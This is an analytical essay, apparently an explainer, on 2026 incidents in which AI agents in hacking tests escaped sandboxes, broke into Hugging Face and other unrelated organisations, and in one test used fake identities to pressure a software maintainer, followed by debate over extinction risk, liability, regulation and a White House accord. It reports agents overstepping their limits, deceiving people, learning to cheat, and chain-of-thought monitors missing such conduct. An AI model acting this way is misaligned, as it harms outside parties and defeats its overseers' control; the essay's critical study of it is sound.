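On PBS, Brangham used the word "rogue" but doubted it was the right one. Marcus said people lack everyday words for what agents do and slip into describing them as human. He blamed the break-in mainly on OpenAI, which he thought had neglected basic sandboxing and monitoring and ignored warning signs. He read out the agent's sentence about being "arguably unauthorized" and said OpenAI should have had a system looking for such statements. He said cybersecurity companies were laughing at OpenAI and summed up their verdict as "amateur hour". He wanted binding standards and criminal liability from the government.

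On this reading, "rogue AI" is faulty software that a company has failed to control, and the word "rogue" is misleading because it draws attention away from the company.

Others think the agents pursued their aims against the wishes of the people in charge. Researchers call this misalignment, meaning that a model does not reliably act as its developers intend. OpenAI leaned toward this view when it called the break-in a "warning shot" and wrote of "dangerous actions that no human directed". But OpenAI also named missing safeguards as a cause alongside misaligned models, which supports much of Marcus's criticism.

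Marcus was right about the monitoring. OpenAI already had programs that read its models' chains of thought, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of this monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI has since improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident. The company also found that the instructions and software it uses for the public ChatGPT can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test.

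Marcus was less fair about the sandbox. OpenAI had built and tested one, and the agents got out through previously unknown flaws. Still, OpenAI had put a service with an internet connection within reach of agents whose task was hacking.

How far the agents acted against instructions depends on the case.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic's first three incidents | British test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got around the block | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
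| What the agents knew about limits | Their task was to attack one program, and many wrote that Hugging Face was outside it | Instructions said there was no internet access but did not say which systems were off limits | No instruction to stay off the internet or avoid deceiving people |
| Real targets | Hugging Face, a customer of another cloud company, OpenAI itself | Companies and accounts unrelated to the exercises | A software project and its maintainer |

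The evidence that agents defied their instructions is strongest at OpenAI, where agents wrote that they were exceeding their task. In the other incidents, the testers had left the limits vague or assumed that the model would respect unstated ones. Vagueness doesn't excuse the conduct, because a new employee given a vague instruction would still know not to invent people and use them to pressure a stranger, but better instructions might have prevented some of it. Anthropic found that Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

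Agents can behave this way without ambitions of their own. People had given these agents their goals, and the agents ignored the limits on how to reach them. Anthropic found no evidence that its models had goals beyond their assigned exercises. Most of OpenAI's agents were trying to pass their test, although some drifted into gathering passwords and information for the group.

Anthropic's first reading of its own incidents was close to Marcus's. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because Claude had kept writing that the internet around it was simulated. By September it had moved toward the other reading, having decided that Claude's reasoning was biased toward concluding that the internet was simulated and that its models had been reckless. Anthropic regretted having relied on what Claude said it believed.

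The replays are also evidence against Marcus's claim that agents do not understand an instruction not to cause harm. Mythos 5 could correctly describe its attack as harmful to a real person, so a lack of understanding is a poor explanation for why it went ahead. But his practical conclusion still holds, because nobody should rely on the instruction alone if a model disobeys "DO NOT ATTACK" in three runs out of 25.

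In testing, Anthropic's new monitors that read chains of thought after the fact missed the Mythos 5 upload, because the model's repeated claims about a simulation led them to classify it as involving no real harm. The company's new live monitors, which can block an action, caught the behavior reliably. A law that only required companies to monitor their agents would allow either kind.

### What each reading means for responsibility and rules

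If the problem is poor control, the state can require good sandboxes and working monitors and punish companies that lack them, much as ordinary safety law does. If the models are also misaligned, regulators have to look at how companies train them, and a company with excellent security might still have to hold a model back. OpenAI's findings suggest that misalignment was part of the problem. During a training run that fed into its research model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them for ways to cheat. The training rewarded them for it, and a sandbox inspection would not have revealed this.

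People are responsible under either interpretation. A company that trains an agent and connects it to the world cannot blame the agent, any more than a dog's owner can blame the dog. But several parties may share responsibility. Anthropic made Mythos 5, an outside partner built the faulty exercise, and a government institute ran the British test with the filters off. Rules that apply only to frontier developers, or a lawsuit against the developer alone, would not reach everyone whose decisions mattered. Lawsuits over the Hugging Face break-in were filed later in the year.

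Criminal liability, which Marcus asked for, may also make it harder to learn from accidents. OpenAI let METR in voluntarily, and METR admitted that not wanting to discourage other companies from doing the same had affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions. A company that fears prosecution has more reason to keep investigators out. Aviation partly solves this problem by having investigators look for causes separately from the courts, and METR wants something similar for AI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR asks companies to keep records of such incidents and to have the most serious ones examined, ideally by independent researchers. If the law required this, investigators would depend less on a company's goodwill. Both readings support this rule, because it takes an investigation to find out whether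 a failure came from the model, the security around it or both.

### No deaths, and limited evidence of physical danger

None of the companies or investigators reported any deaths or injuries from these incidents. As far as their accounts show, the agents accessed data, code and login details, but no equipment that keeps people alive.

The incidents show that agents can break into an organization that has nothing to do with their task, without anyone directing them to. That is the first step in the scenario that would make Marcus's warning come true. For someone to die, the agent would also have to reach and disrupt a system that lives depend on, and the staff would have to fail to cope without it. The July incidents did not test those later steps. The agents were working on hacking tests with safeguards off, and UK AISI saw no clear sign of similar behavior outside testing. The incidents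 therefore cannot be used to estimate how often an ordinary customer's agent would break into an unrelated organization.

Some of the agents' accidental damage may be more relevant to physical safety than the break-ins. OpenAI's agents shut down an internal service on 4 July by using it too heavily, and Opus 4.7 deleted a real company's records. In a hospital, an outage or a missing record can delay treatment even if nobody intends harm. Later tests on simulated company networks are better evidence of how far a determined attack could get. In the British case, the institute judged that the margin had sometimes been narrow and had depended on alert people rather than on a technical barrier that would stop a more capable agent.

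## September 2026: warnings of extinction and Marcus's narrower warning

The agents that attacked outside targets in the summer killed nobody. In September, people who build such systems began to warn publicly that AI could kill everyone, and about a week later President Trump dismissed the idea. Marcus took the unusual position of asking the public to stop using generative AI while telling them not to worry about extinction.

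### Warnings from inside the companies

On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay titled *An Alien Mind*. He expected progress to continue until AI systems increasingly drove their own development, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. He warned that "This is a time that calls for extreme caution" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, a commentary with the same title). He said the field's core problem was alignment, which he described as getting AI to "try to do the right thing" by human standards. He wrote that no laboratory had solved it well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer.

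According to The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI ‘An Alien Mind’* (2026), he also admitted that reading models' chains of thought was becoming a less reliable way to monitor them, partly because the models were getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. This is a problem for Marcus as well as for OpenAI, because in August he said the company should have had a system looking for sentences like "arguably unauthorized", and such a system works only while agents write their intentions down.

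Two days after the essay, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry. Coxon, 27, had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people who make AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Parekh's *AI* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that he thought things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

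Stanciuc (2026) explained in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. Researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems.

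Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", or AI far more capable than people.

The 10 percent figure drew most of the attention, but the remark about the plan is better evidence. Hubinger runs the work in question, so he is well placed to know whether a plan exists, while nobody is as well placed to know the odds of extinction. In Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, Josh Marshall complained that AI researchers were putting probabilities on things they had no framework for estimating. The figure shows how worried a well-informed person was, but it is not a measurement of the risk.

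Skeptics have long suspected that companies talk about doom to make their products seem powerful. Coxon denied that this was a "marketing stunt", and the circumstances support him. He was giving up a career, and Hubinger was telling the public that his employer had no plan just as the company prepared to sell shares. Marcus thought some of the talk might be marketing but that at least some people at the companies meant it.

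On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors. The break-in at Hugging Face had also shown him what a more capable group of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

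Amodei's warning is more useful than Hubinger's because it describes a mechanism and gives a date, so readers can compare it with what agents do in hacking tests in 2027. It also comes from someone who thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when Marcus signed the letter asking for one. Amodei said the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones.

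Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with access similar to an employee's. He also proposed that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. Anthropic immediately committed to accepting such evaluators. Amodei did not propose halting training, and he expected progress to still seem fast. His plan would also benefit Anthropic commercially, because a coordinated slowdown keeps rivals from overtaking a company that slows down.

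On 14 September, Trump rejected the calls for more oversight (PBS News, *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls*, 2026). He called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, September 2026).

### Marcus calls for a boycott

Marcus published his boycott post on 9 September, the day of Hubinger's reply, and quoted the reply as a reason to act. He argued that if the companies admitted they had no plan and the government was too close to them to make one, the public would have to apply the pressure. He had left the Senate feeling hopeful in 2023, but now wrote that he had "lost faith in our government", because Congress had not put anything substantial to a vote.

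He aimed the boycott at what he called "incorrigible AI", meaning AI that people cannot trust or align with human values. He wanted companies to stop building it, or at least to stop deploying it and connecting it to the internet, until they had better answers. The boycott would end once the companies fixed these problems. He opposed a permanent ban on AI or superintelligence, whereas Senator Bernie Sanders had responded to Coxon by promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

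As a technical solution, Marcus also proposed returning to deterministic AI, meaning programs that always give the same output for the same input. He pointed out that no search engine or route planner had ever broken out of a sandbox by itself, but determinism is probably not the reason. A route planner cannot write and run attack code. An engineer can also make a language model nearly deterministic by having it always choose the most probable next word, and it would then repeat the same bad decision whenever it got the same input. Marcus's solution requires programs that reliably follow rules, which are harder to build than deterministic ones.

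Marcus expected people to object that China would carry on without the United States, and replied that the two countries should make a deal. He did not explain how a consumer boycott, which he called a last resort, would help bring one about. A boycott would also address the danger only indirectly, since most of the trouble at Hugging Face came from a model that was never on sale. Lost sales could push OpenAI to be more careful, but they could also leave it with less money for security.

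### Why Marcus thinks humanity would survive

In the boycott post, Marcus summed up his view of the risks as "my p(doom) is low; my p(dystopia) is high". In AI, "p(doom)" means a person's estimate of the probability that AI will destroy humanity. Marcus worried about pathogens designed with AI, wars started or worsened by AI-generated disinformation, and hacks that destroy critical infrastructure, any of which could kill a great many people.

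He already held this position in 2023, when he declined to sign a statement by Sam Altman and others that ranked "the risk of extinction" from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023). He asked why people who believed in such a risk were working on AI. That year he also described a scenario in which someone uses AI to cause chaos in the markets, Americans blame Russia, and the two countries slide toward nuclear war. "Extinction? I don't know," he added, according to Briefly's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*.

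Marcus set out his reasons in The Times Literary Supplement in 2025, in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a best seller by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He pointed his newsletter's readers to the review in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, where he summed up his advice as "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." He returned to the argument on 10 September 2026, after Coxon told the television host Anderson Cooper that humans might not be here in five years.

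Marcus wrote that even if machines wanted to take over, were smarter than people, and could not be unplugged, they would still have to kill every last human being to cause extinction, and he had never seen anyone explain that step well. He argued that it would be very hard. People live all over the world, so a disaster that destroys one region can spare another. They vary genetically, so a disease that kills most of them may leave some who can resist it. They would also fight back once they understood what was happening. He expected such a war to cause casualties but not extinction.

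Killing everyone can be far less likely than killing most people. If 100 isolated communities each had a 95 percent chance of being wiped out, independently of the others, the chance that all 100 would die is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. On average, 95 of them would die. Marcus's argument about extinction could therefore be right, and the worst disaster in history would still be possible.

### The reply from those who fear extinction

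Yudkowsky has been pessimistic for years. In April 2022 he announced, supposedly as an April Fools' joke, that his research institute's new strategy was "death with dignity" (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). In their book, he and Soares argue that AI companies are trying to build systems smarter than humans at everything, and that success would end life on Earth, according to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*

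Their best answer to the resilience argument is that a superintelligent system might wipe out humanity without waging war, hating humans or hunting them down. Its goals would require energy and materials, and if it kept building power plants and factories, their waste heat could eventually make the planet too hot to live on. In the arithmetic above, each community's fate was separate, but all 100 share one atmosphere, and genetic variety would not protect anyone if the oceans boiled. A superintelligence could also deliberately seek out and kill any survivors, which a virus cannot do.

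Mowshowitz, who shares their concern, responds to people who find it hard to fear a machine that makes silly mistakes. He argues that an AI good enough at improving AI could be deadly even if it is worse than humans at other things, because it could then improve itself at those too. Pachocki similarly wrote in his essay that a system only needs to surpass "enough" human abilities to be dangerous.

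The reply is convincing for an AI that already controls an industrial economy, but much less so about how the AI would gain that control. Factories and power plants take years to build, and people would have to fail to stop the construction throughout that time. Marcus called the book's account of how extinction would happen weak and unconvincing. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess program without knowing which moves it will play. But a chess program starts with the same pieces as its opponent, while an AI would start without factories or an army and depend on people for its electricity.

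Marcus and those who fear extinction disagree about several matters of fact.

| Question | Those who fear extinction | Marcus |
|---|---|---|
| When will AI be smarter than people? | Perhaps within a few years, as AI speeds up its own development | Presumably at some point, but not soon |
| Will it try to take over? | Probably, since power is useful for almost any goal | He sees no sign of it now and does not expect it soon |
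| Could it kill everyone if it tried? | Yes | Very unlikely |
| Does anyone know how to make it safe? | No | No |

Marcus's poor record on mathematics is a reason to trust him less on timing, and Pachocki could see OpenAI's unpublished results. But the resilience argument depends less on slow progress, because it already assumes that the machines are smarter. It is strongest against Coxon's deadline, since even a very capable AI would have little time before 2030 to build the machinery that the Yudkowsky and Soares scenario needs. It is much weaker when applied to the end of the century.

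Past predictions don't settle whether the warnings are right either. In *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, Shariatmadari (2025) listed failed prophecies of disaster, including Yudkowsky's own claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". He also pointed out that someone can be overconfident, repeatedly wrong about doom and still right this time. One of his examples, the Y2K computer bug, may not have been a false alarm, because programmers spent years fixing the software before the date arrived.

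Marcus also doesn't say how low his p(doom) is, which matters because he advises people not to worry. With about eight billion people alive, a 1 percent chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, as many as a very severe pandemic would cause. He gives good reasons to put the near-term risk well below Hubinger's 10 percent, but it would have to be much lower still to justify ignoring extinction.

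### Is the alarm a panic or a distraction?

While some people thought Marcus was not worried enough, others thought the whole alarm was a mistake. They did so for nearly opposite reasons. David Sacks told CBS News on 14 September that the alarm was "becoming a panic" and left safety to the developers. (Fox's columnist David Marcus is a different person from Gary Marcus.)

The word "panic" fits some of the coverage of Coxon better than Amodei's essay, which discussed a particular incident and proposed inspections. If, as Sacks holds, developers are the right people to judge whether AI is safe, it is hard to dismiss the head of one company and the chief scientist of another when they say that AI is advancing too fast.

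On the same day, the journalist Karl Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, argued that talk of doomsday distracts the public from the deadlier problem that the agencies meant to protect people no longer work. He also considered the AI companies' managers unethical. His examples of ordinary harm included companies that use automation to deny people health care or weaken organized labor. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, called Coxon's claim "absolutely preposterous" and referred readers to Marcus for a more thoughtful treatment.

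Bode's attack was partly mistaken. He accused Hubinger of predicting that software would become sentient and kill everyone, but Hubinger had not mentioned sentience. A program does not need to be sentient to break into a computer, as events that summer had shown. Bode also stressed that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. Marcus, who was critical of Coxon's forecast, defended him on this point, noting that Coxon had already spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI.

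Still, Marcus agreed with much of what Bode said. Both feared that criminals or hostile states would use AI to make biological weapons or bring down a power grid, and neither trusted the government to prevent it. Marcus also had his own version of the complaint about distraction. He wrote that every time "Doomers", his word for people who expect AI to destroy humanity, repeat their warning, investors "toss in billions more", which makes the leading companies richer and more powerful. The warnings may have helped to advertise AI, but investors could also see that sales were growing fast, and Marcus offered no way to tell how much each contributed.

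Bode thinks the real problem with AI is bad or ignorant people, so better regulators and more honest companies would deal with most of it, while Marcus thinks language models are unreliable whoever runs them. Marcus also took Coxon more seriously as a witness than Bode did. In a passage Marshall quoted in Talking Points Memo, Marcus said Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do soon but had given a "plausible" account of dangerous thinking inside the laboratories. Marshall took this to mean that extinction itself was not implausible, but Marcus had vouched only for the description of what people at the companies think.

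The charge of distraction is fair when a frightening headline replaces reporting on a real harm. It is a weaker guide to policy, because some of the same rules would help with both the feared harm and the real one. Bode says the country lacks a regulator that works, and an agency with the staff and legal power to inspect OpenAI's tests would be one.

### Why deaths are reason enough

The history of medicines shows that a warning can justify regulation without involving extinction. In 1937, an American company sold a liquid antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous solvent. More than 100 people died, many of them children. Customers had no means of checking the drug for themselves, and no law had required the company to test it for safety. The government could seize it only because the label wrongly called it an "elixir", a word that implied it contained alcohol. The next year, Congress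 required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them.

People harmed by AI may have even less say than patients, who at least choose to take a drug. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and if an agent shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital's patients would not have agreed to that either. The comparison is weaker on evidence, because Congress acted after more than 100 deaths from one product, while Marcus was asking for rules before anyone had died in an agent's break-in.

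Congress could learn from the disaster of 1937 because nearly everyone survived it, but nobody could correct the law after an AI failure that killed everyone. Someone who accepts Hubinger's estimate therefore has a reason to want worldwide limits on training itself. Marcus's list of dangers gives less support to such limits, but it does support monitoring, inspections, and withdrawing products that prove dangerous, all of which a government can adjust as it learns.

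The two camps can want the same first step, which is to give outsiders the power to look inside AI companies. Amodei and Marcus both wanted this, though they disagreed about whether the world needed Anthropic's products. Amodei compared his embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and he asked governments to make other frontier companies accept them too. Marcus had also pointed to finance as his model two weeks earlier.

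## The White House accord, lawsuits and regulation: the dispute of September 2026

On the evening of 16 September, two days after Trump rejected the calls for more oversight, David Sacks shared an interview on X with Joe Lonsdale, an investor and co-founder of Palantir. Lonsdale wanted AI companies to pay for the damage they cause, and he attacked the idea of regulating them. Sacks had told CBS News that week that safety was up to the developers. Lonsdale would demand more of the companies than Sacks did, since a developer that expects to pay for accidents has a financial reason to prevent them.

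### Lawsuits instead of regulation

Marcus replied the next day that nobody had to choose. "In aviation, we have both. And *need* both," he wrote on X, and he asked why AI should be any different. In a longer follow-up post, he complained that Lonsdale's argument was becoming common on the "technolibertarian right".

Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, broadened his point. For cars, planes, drugs and financial services, she wrote, the country has government standards, verification, incident reporting and investigation, and liability "both for violations and for harms". For an aircraft door, for example, a standard sets how strong the latch must be, and an inspector tests it before the plane flies. If the latch slips in service, the airline reports it and investigators find out why. If the door hurts someone, the manufacturer pays, and it may have to pay a penalty for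 a substandard latch even if no one is hurt.

That last penalty matters for AI because many of the known incidents were near misses. In the British test, an agent used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer, who refused the malicious code. Anyone suing for harm would have had little to claim, even though safety rules exist to stop that kind of conduct.

Aviation supports Marcus's argument well. Lawsuits should work better there than in most industries, because a plane crash is almost impossible to hide and the victims' families know which airline to sue. Governments still license pilots and certify aircraft. But aviation also shows how regulation can fail. Two of Boeing's 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after the Federal Aviation Administration had let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety review. Creating an agency to regulate AI would likewise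 not be enough if AI companies did their own safety reviews.

Mark Cuban, another investor, saw a different weakness in relying on lawsuits alone. He told Sacks that this approach assumed the country could pass new laws for AI or work out how to apply the old ones, and asked, "Who do you trust to do this the right way?" Someone in government has to decide, for instance, whether a company is liable for an attack that none of its employees ordered. People who distrust government therefore cannot avoid it by choosing the courts, although they may reasonably trust judges more than regulators.

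### Senator Hawley's question

Josh Hawley had raised the same alternative at the Senate hearing in May 2023, and Marcus reprinted their exchange in his reply to Sacks. Hawley doubted that a new AI agency would work, because agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". A captured agency comes to serve the industry it oversees, often because the two share staff, information and political friends. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked. He proposed a federal right for private citizens to sue AI companies, alone or in class actions, over harms such as false medical advice.

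Sam Altman thought that people could already sue under other laws, but agreed that clearer laws would be a good thing. Marcus said Hawley's plan would make a lot of lawyers wealthy and would be too slow. Hawley asked whether he really thought it would be slower than Congress. "Yes, I do," Marcus said. "In some ways." He said lawsuits can take a decade or more. Hawley replied that the threat of a lawsuit alone was powerful, and asked how IBM would like someone to sue it for a hundred billion dollars.

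Marcus said he did not want to give up lawsuits, but he saw gaps in the law, including on copyright and mass-produced false information. If a foreign government uses AI to make billions of false stories, each one may do too little damage to any one person to justify a lawsuit, even if together they distort an election. Nobody was sure whether chatbots fell under Section 230, the law that protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post.

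Hawley was right about Congress. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it was still at an impasse over AI more than three years later. Hawley was also right that a legal threat can work long before a verdict, because a company that fears losing in court in 2034 may pay for better security in 2026.

Marcus was right that the law has gaps. Duball reports that Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares, warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said it was unclear which laws might apply to harm from chatbots. This uncertainty can make a cautious company more careful, but it also lets an optimistic one assume it will win in court.

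Judges can close some gaps without waiting for Congress. In 1932, a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather forecasts. Most tug companies did not provide radios, but the court decided that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a precaution. A class action over the Hugging Face break-in may give a court a similar opportunity. According to Duball, the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow filed it in San Francisco under a California law against computer fraud. They argue that OpenAI cannot use the fact that its agents acted on their own as a defense. If the court agrees, other companies will know that they are responsible for what their agents do.

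Hawley's worry about capture is a serious objection to the agency Marcus wanted. The agency would need experts whom AI companies can pay far more, and those companies have political influence. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that some of the biggest personal gifts to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political action committee, came in 2025 from people who run or invest in AI companies. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million. But capture is an even stronger objection to self-regulation, because the company already employs its inspectors. By 2026 Hawley himself wanted both liability and regulation.

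### When are lawsuits enough?

The economist Steven Shavell gave the standard answer in 1984, in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*. He reasoned that a company that must pay for all the harm it causes will take every precaution that costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent, without an official telling it which ones to take. Whether this works depends on who understands the risk, whether the company can pay, whether anyone will sue it, and how much lawsuits and regulation each cost to run.

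The company's ability to pay is the easiest of these to put into numbers. Suppose that an AI company is worth $10 billion and has a product with a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is 1 percent of $100 billion, or $1 billion. But the company cannot pay out more than it has, so its expected payment is

probability of harm × the smaller of the harm and the company's worth = 0.01 × $10 billion = $0.1 billion

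If a safety measure costing $0.3 billion would remove the risk, society would come out $0.7 billion ahead. But the company would spend $0.3 billion to save itself $0.1 billion, so it has a reason to skip the measure even if it calculates correctly and expects to lose in court.

It also has no financial reason to make a disaster smaller. A backup system that cut the damage from $100 billion to $20 billion would spare the public $0.8 billion in expected harm, but the company would go bankrupt either way. Likewise, if courts awarded $10 million for each death, the company would run out of money after 1,000 deaths, and further deaths would cost it nothing.

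| Company's worth | Expected harm | Company's expected payment | Expected harm left to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 billion | $0.01 billion | $0.99 billion |
| $10 billion | $1 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.9 billion |
| $100 billion or more | $1 billion | $1 billion | None |

The bottom row is closest to the largest AI companies. In late September, OpenAI was reportedly seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and Anthropic saw a path to more than $2 trillion, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Their owners have a lot to lose from a $100 billion judgment, so Hawley's threat could work on them. It would work less well on a smaller developer, or on a start-up that connects someone else's model to a hospital's computers. These valuations also depend on hopes of future sales, which a disaster might destroy, leaving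 victims with much less to collect.

Lawmakers could require smaller companies to buy insurance. An insurer covering the full $100 billion would charge roughly the expected harm of $1 billion, plus its costs, and less if the company reduced the risk. This keeps much of what people like about liability, but an insurance requirement is itself a regulation. Insurers would also struggle to set a price, because there is no long record of AI disasters from which to estimate the 1 percent chance.

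Even a rich company pays nothing if nobody sues it. Shavell thought this likely when a harm is spread thinly over many people, takes years to appear or is hard to trace. Attacks by AI agents can be very hard to trace. After Hugging Face shut out the intruders, OpenAI took a week to connect them with its own agents. If OpenAI had missed the connection or kept quiet, Hugging Face might never have known whom to sue. In the invented example, a company with a 50 percent chance of avoiding a lawsuit would expect to pay only $0.05 billion. Kornbluh's incident reporting would help, because victims cannot sue if they do not know where an attack came from.

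A company tends to understand its product better than an official does. This usually favors lawsuits over regulation, because liability leaves the company free to choose its own precautions. Trump made a similar point on 29 September when he told reporters, as Duball quotes him, "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." But Shavell's reasoning assumes that the company pays when it misjudges the risk, so the company's expertise is not a reason to have neither liability nor regulation.

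Inspectors have to be paid every year, while courts need to act only after someone has been hurt. That expense is a strong reason not to send an inspector to every small business that uses a chatbot. It matters less for frontier developers, because there are so few that one modest agency could visit them all.

Shavell concluded that society should often use both lawsuits and regulation. He thought a company that obeys the rules should still be open to lawsuits, since otherwise it would never do more than the rules require. This is close to what Marcus and Kornbluh wanted, but Shavell's conclusion does not settle how strict the rules should be. A regulator who made the company in the example spend $3 billion to remove $1 billion of expected harm would leave the country worse off.

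### The accord

On 29 September Trump hosted the leaders of the main American AI companies for lunch at the White House. Afterward he announced that they had signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and that day he ordered federal agencies to use it. Besides Trump, the signatories were Amodei for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on.

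The document has one page of text and one of signatures. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives its contents in detail, and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the wording. Each company committed itself to "four layers of controls and audits":

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and how well aligned they are, both in training and after release, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also makes sure that they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
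- **An internal team.** Employees with the necessary authority check that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent organization assesses the same controls.
- **A board committee.** Independent members of the board of directors receive reports from everyone involved and see to it that problems are fixed.

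The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards as models improve. They added that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and promised to carry out the steps either way.

Some of this directly addresses the summer's events. The promise about hacking covers training as well as release, so it applies to research models like the one behind most of the trouble at Hugging Face. The board committee could also be useful, because safety staff can go to it if a manager ignores them.

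The important weakness of the accord is that the auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. Before the break-in, OpenAI had programs that read its models' chains of thought, but it did not run them on the hacking tests. An auditor who checked only whether the programs worked where OpenAI meant them to work could have found nothing wrong. A regulator, or a judge in a lawsuit, could ask the more useful question of whether OpenAI should have run them on the tests as well.

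### "Morally binding"

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, accurately described the accord as a set of "commitments that are voluntary on behalf of the industry" (quoted in Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but unlike a constitution, it has no courts to enforce it.

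Trump gave a reason to expect the companies to keep their word. "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake," he said, according to Scribner and colleagues, and he expected them to police each other. Reputation can discipline a company, and an airline that keeps crashing will lose its passengers whatever the law says. But something had already gone badly wrong at OpenAI in July, and ten weeks later investors were reportedly discussing a $1.4 trillion valuation for the company. Rivals would be glad to expose each other's failures, but they cannot see into each other's test systems. The public learned about that summer's incidents mostly from the companies responsible.

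Nobody announced any way to enforce the accord. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no mention of consequences for a company that broke its promises, and noted that companies could apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings to themselves. An evaluator who depends on a company for future work has a reason to be lenient. Publishing the findings would help, since other experts could then criticize a lenient report. Zuckerberg said the accord was meant to assure Americans that the technology was trustworthy, but secret audits can do little for public trust. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from earlier that month, cited by The Straits Times, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

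Trump also said that he might appoint a board of about ten people to watch over the industry and would soon name an official to oversee the agreement. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Although senior officials can put a lot of pressure on a company in private, they cannot fine it for breaking a promise that has no legal force.

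PBS News posted its interview with Marcus at 6:55 that evening, under a headline quoting his view that self-regulation was "not enough". Two hours earlier, Scribner and colleagues had still been waiting for the accord's full details, so Marcus had little time to study them. He was probably objecting to self-regulation itself more than to the accord's wording. That would fit his call since August for standards that companies would be punished for ignoring.

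Other critics agreed with him. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was wary of putting "so much faith in self-policing" and expected the consequences of hacking incidents to grow as models improved. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, wanted both legal liability and regulation, as well as an end to the race that pushes companies into unsafe decisions. Both spoke to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), whose article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* points out that the companies were already doing some of what they had just promised.

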